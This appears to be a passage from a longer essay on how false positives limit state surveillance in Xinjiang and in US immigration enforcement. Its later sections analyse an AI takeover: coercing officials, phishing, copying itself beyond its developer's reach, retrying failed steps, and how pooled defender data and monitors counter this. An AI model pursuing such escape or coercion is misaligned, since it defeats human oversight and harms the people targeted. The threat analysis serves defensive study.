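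ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, obtained a secret bulletin about one week in June 2017, when the platform listed 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested 706 more, a total of two-thirds of the list. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. Some of the rest had died, and other people were using their ID cards.

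The leaked instructions told officials to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion, so the high rate of detention isn't evidence that the platform was accurate. Human Rights Watch (2020) studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of them, and didn't allege that any of those had committed or planned violence. Four in five of that 10% were on the list because of what a relative had done. One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Another person was listed for losing an ID card that somebody else then used, so even a false match could be grounds for detention.

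Phone searches in Xinjiang show that accurate matching can still produce bad conclusions. Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed leaked data on nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in Urumqi, the region's capital, over nine months in 2017 and 2018. An app checked each phone for exact copies of about 50,000 files on a police list and found matches on about 1,400 phones. It would very rarely have mistaken one file for another, but 57% of the roughly 1,000 different files it found were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

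The figures for phones are less lopsided. Of the flagged phones, 12% held common religious material, while 42% held violent or gruesome files, some apparently from groups such as Mexican drug cartels. 4% held calls for violence, though 48% held files that Human Rights Watch couldn't identify. The system was nearly perfect at finding banned files but probably very poor at finding people planning violence.

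### Immigration enforcement in the United States

ICE uses ELITE, an app built by the data company Palantir. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the app maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a confidence score for their address. Fortune (2026) reports that the app's data sources include Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

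An ICE witness in Oregon testified that leads from the agency's surveillance app were, generally speaking, "not accurate", according to a federal judge's February 2026 opinion reported in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The app could show anyone with an "immigration nexus", which might mean a past application by someone who is now a citizen.

Weak leads can be enough to choose a place to raid. Suppose the map shows 40 people at one apartment complex, and each address has only a 30% chance of being current. An officer looking for one person there will probably fail. But a team that will arrest any of the 40 can expect about 12 to live there, and the chance that none do is less than one in a million if the errors are independent. If all 40 addresses came from one old list, the errors wouldn't be independent, and the team might find nobody.

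ICE used the app in roughly this way before a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. Officers went to an apartment complex that one of them had called "target rich" and checked number plates against a database. They followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. An officer photographed the woman who later became the lead plaintiff and ran her picture through Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app. The first search returned a "similar person" and the second returned someone different.

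Agents arrested more than 30 farmworkers in the raid, and lawyers reached only five of them. All five have been released and their detentions declared unlawful, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025). Nobody knows how the others' cases would have gone if lawyers had reached them, and an unlawful detention doesn't mean that the person had a right to live in the country.

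The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, barred ICE from arresting people in Oregon without a warrant unless the agent first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape before the agent can get one. The government appealed in April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. A perfect database would not have satisfied this rule, because knowing who someone is doesn't establish that they are likely to flee.

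Two newer plans could spread errors further. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE has combined voter data with other records and wants to move it into ELITE. If that data includes wrong citizenship flags like those SAVE has produced, the same mistake could affect someone's vote and then send agents to their home. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the agency plans to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies an app that scans a face to check immigration status. Even a low error rate would then produce many false matches.

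### Do false positives hold a repressive state back?

Ball (2026) argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed that it doesn't work as intended. He helped report Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency, which by his account had more data than it could process. Now that AI can read the data, he thinks policy and budgets are the only remaining obstacles to effective mass surveillance.

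Evidence from Xinjiang supports a stronger version of his argument, that surveillance can be devastating even when it works badly. An official there told Human Rights Watch that local authorities had arrest quotas, and that officers began arresting people at random, including drunks and people who argued with their neighbours. For an agency with a quota, finding enough people to arrest matters more than identifying the right ones. An ICE agent in the Oregon case testified to verbal orders for each team to aim for eight arrests a day. The White House adviser Stephen Miller had spoken of 3,000 a day nationally, but the government told a court that no such formal policy existed, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE* (2025).

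Whether a flag is false also depends on what the state wants. Ms. T was a false positive if the aim was to prevent terrorism, but a correct match if it was to cut Uyghurs off from relatives abroad. Her sister has had no direct contact with the family since. Some searches have no right answer, so nobody could calculate an error rate for them. In a hypothetical from Just Security, for example, an analyst asks an LLM who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views.

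False positives can also weaken surveillance by using up officers' time. The same Xinjiang official said nobody could finish all the checks the platform required if they took them seriously. Officers began asking villagers leading questions, such as whether they had been working in the fields, and recording that everything was fine. "Everyone wants to leave," the official said. A real plotter who gave the expected answer would have passed. The bulletin also described some flagged students and government officials as "difficult to handle", so mistakes about influential people may harm a state more.

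Random arrests can also weaken the incentive to obey. Suppose dissent carries a 50% risk of detention and obedience a 5% risk, so obeying lowers the risk by 45 points. If police then detain 40% of everyone at random, the risks rise to 70% and 43%, and obeying lowers the risk by only 27 points. ICIJ cites reports that police in some Xinjiang villages had orders to round up nearly 40% of adults. But Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ she thinks the apparent randomness is deliberate, because people who don't know what will get them detained live in fear. They may then give up anything that could look suspicious, such as praying or phoning abroad.

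Operation Metro Surge, a federal immigration campaign in Minnesota in early 2026, suggests that fear depends more on what agents do than on how good their data is. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch finding that residents stayed at home for weeks because agents' use of force was excessive and unpredictable. The city of Minneapolis estimated that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests. Agents used the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify throughout, but it took thousands of agents on the streets to keep residents at home.

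False positives therefore seem to limit how well a repressive state finds its real opponents much more than how many people it can harm. They restrain a state mainly when someone holds it accountable for them, as the Oregon court tried to do. China's government denies this account. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated and said that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. Even if there were no incidents, that wouldn't show that the platform identified the right people, because mass detention, checkpoints and travel restrictions could have had the same result.

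### Takeover plans and the data they need

An AI trying to take control from humans would have many possible methods, and most of them don't need detailed files on people.

| Part of a plan | Accurate data on particular people | What errors would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coercing one named official | Essential | One wrong threat could expose the plan |
| Getting a password from any of 1,000 employees | Helpful | Most attempts can fail if nobody connects them |
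| Raising money by fraud | Helpful | Most attempts can fail until banks or police respond |
| Finding security flaws in software | Hardly needed | Wrong guesses cost little on a private copy |
| Copying itself to outside computers | Hardly needed | One success may be enough, but a failure may be noticed |
| Building a weapon | Hardly needed | Failed experiments cost time and materials and may be visible |

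Coercing a named official is closest to the five-step plan, because the AI needs a true secret about the right person and has few substitutes if that person refuses. Bad data is therefore a real obstacle to coercion. It is a much smaller obstacle for an AI that persuades officials by being useful to them, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, because those officials tell the AI what it needs to know.

An attacker trying to steal a password, like one looking for a weak company among 100, needs to succeed only once. Personal details make each phishing email more likely to work, but sending more emails also raises the chance that at least one works, and may be cheaper at first.

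Exploiting software flaws requires a different kind of information. An AI can study a program's code, test attacks on its own copy and discard those that fail without alerting the people who run the real system. In the formula, c is close to zero during this stage. It rises once the AI attacks the real system, which may have different settings or extra monitoring.

An AI attempting a takeover could reduce the risk of every later step by copying itself. While it runs only on its developer's computers, one discovered attempt could end the campaign. If a copy is running somewhere the developer can't reach, shutting down the original won't end the campaign. The copy would still need hardware and a way to pay for it, and a provider might notice the equipment needed to run a large model.

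If one campaign has a 21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent campaigns succeeds is about 90%. But the campaigns wouldn't be independent, because defenders who catch the first will look for the others, and copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes.

Keeping power might require much more data than taking it. An AI trying to suppress resistance in a whole population would face the same problems as the police in Xinjiang, though it might need fewer human officers willing to do the work.

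### Checking, retrying and asking

Catching and retrying failed steps can make an unreliable plan much more reliable. Suppose each of the five steps works 90% of the time, so the whole plan works 59% of the time. If whoever is carrying out the plan notices every failure and can retry that step once with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan 95%. If they notice only half of the failures, the whole plan works about 75% of the time.

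Feedback therefore matters as much as the original data. A thief who tries a stolen password learns at once whether it works. A blackmailer may not discover that a rumour about a minister is false until the minister dismisses the threat. Detention gives almost no feedback, because the system can't distinguish innocent people in a camp from guilty ones.

A second attempt can also show that the first was unreliable. When Mobile Fortify returned two different people for the woman in Oregon, that was a good reason to stop. The judge noted that only fingerprints could have confirmed who she was. Running more photographs through the same app would have been a weaker check, because every result would have come from the same software and database.

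Asking people directly may be the easiest way to fix gaps and errors in the data. An AI assistant that doesn't know who approves payments can ask an employee, who would probably not find the question odd. Ball imagines the FBI using hundreds of AI personas to join protesters' private group chats. The FBI would then mostly avoid having to infer people's views from scattered data, since nearly everyone in such a group is there to protest.

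How reliable the answers are depends on why people give them. Employees make mistakes, protesters who suspect an infiltrator can lie, and a question may warn the target. In Xinjiang, the officers who asked about work in the fields did not want to learn the truth, so the answers added false records to the platform.

### When defenders combine data too

An attacker who makes many attempts also gives defenders many chances to notice. If an AI sends phishing emails to 100 employees and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting theirs, the chance of at least one report is again 99.4%. After 20 emails, it is 64%. Defenders still have to connect the report to the other emails and respond before the attacker uses a stolen password.

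Sharing data makes that easier. If 100 companies keep their reports to themselves, an attacker who fails at one can start afresh at the next, but if they pool the reports, one failure can lead all of them to block the method. Pooling therefore raises c in the formula. When p is 5%, raising c from 2% to 20% cuts the attacker's overall chance of success from 72% to 21%. Any realistic improvement in the personal data the attacker holds probably wouldn't make up for that, since p would have to rise to about 34% to restore the original chance.

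Defenders also have a base-rate problem. If a company's AI agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff must deal with 1,000 false alarms daily. But a company can check its own systems much more easily than a state can check a stranger's loyalty. It can ask an employee whether they authorised a payment, or plant a fake password that no honest user has reason to try. The company also has to protect the combined logs, which would be very useful to an intruder.

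People under surveillance can also combine data. An Indiana man's company made an app meant to track federal law enforcement operations, and Apple removed it from its App Store. The Indiana Lawyer reports that a federal judge has since granted a preliminary injunction against the government's alleged coercion behind the removal. Users of such an app can tolerate many false alarms, because a false alarm may only lead them to take a detour, while a missed operation could lead to an arrest. But they would learn to ignore the app if too many reports were false, including any planted by opponents.

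Courts can use combined records to count a government's errors. Judge Kasubhai found a pattern of unlawful arrests by comparing evidence from separate cases. He ordered the government to report every 30 days on warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon and to document the facts behind each one.
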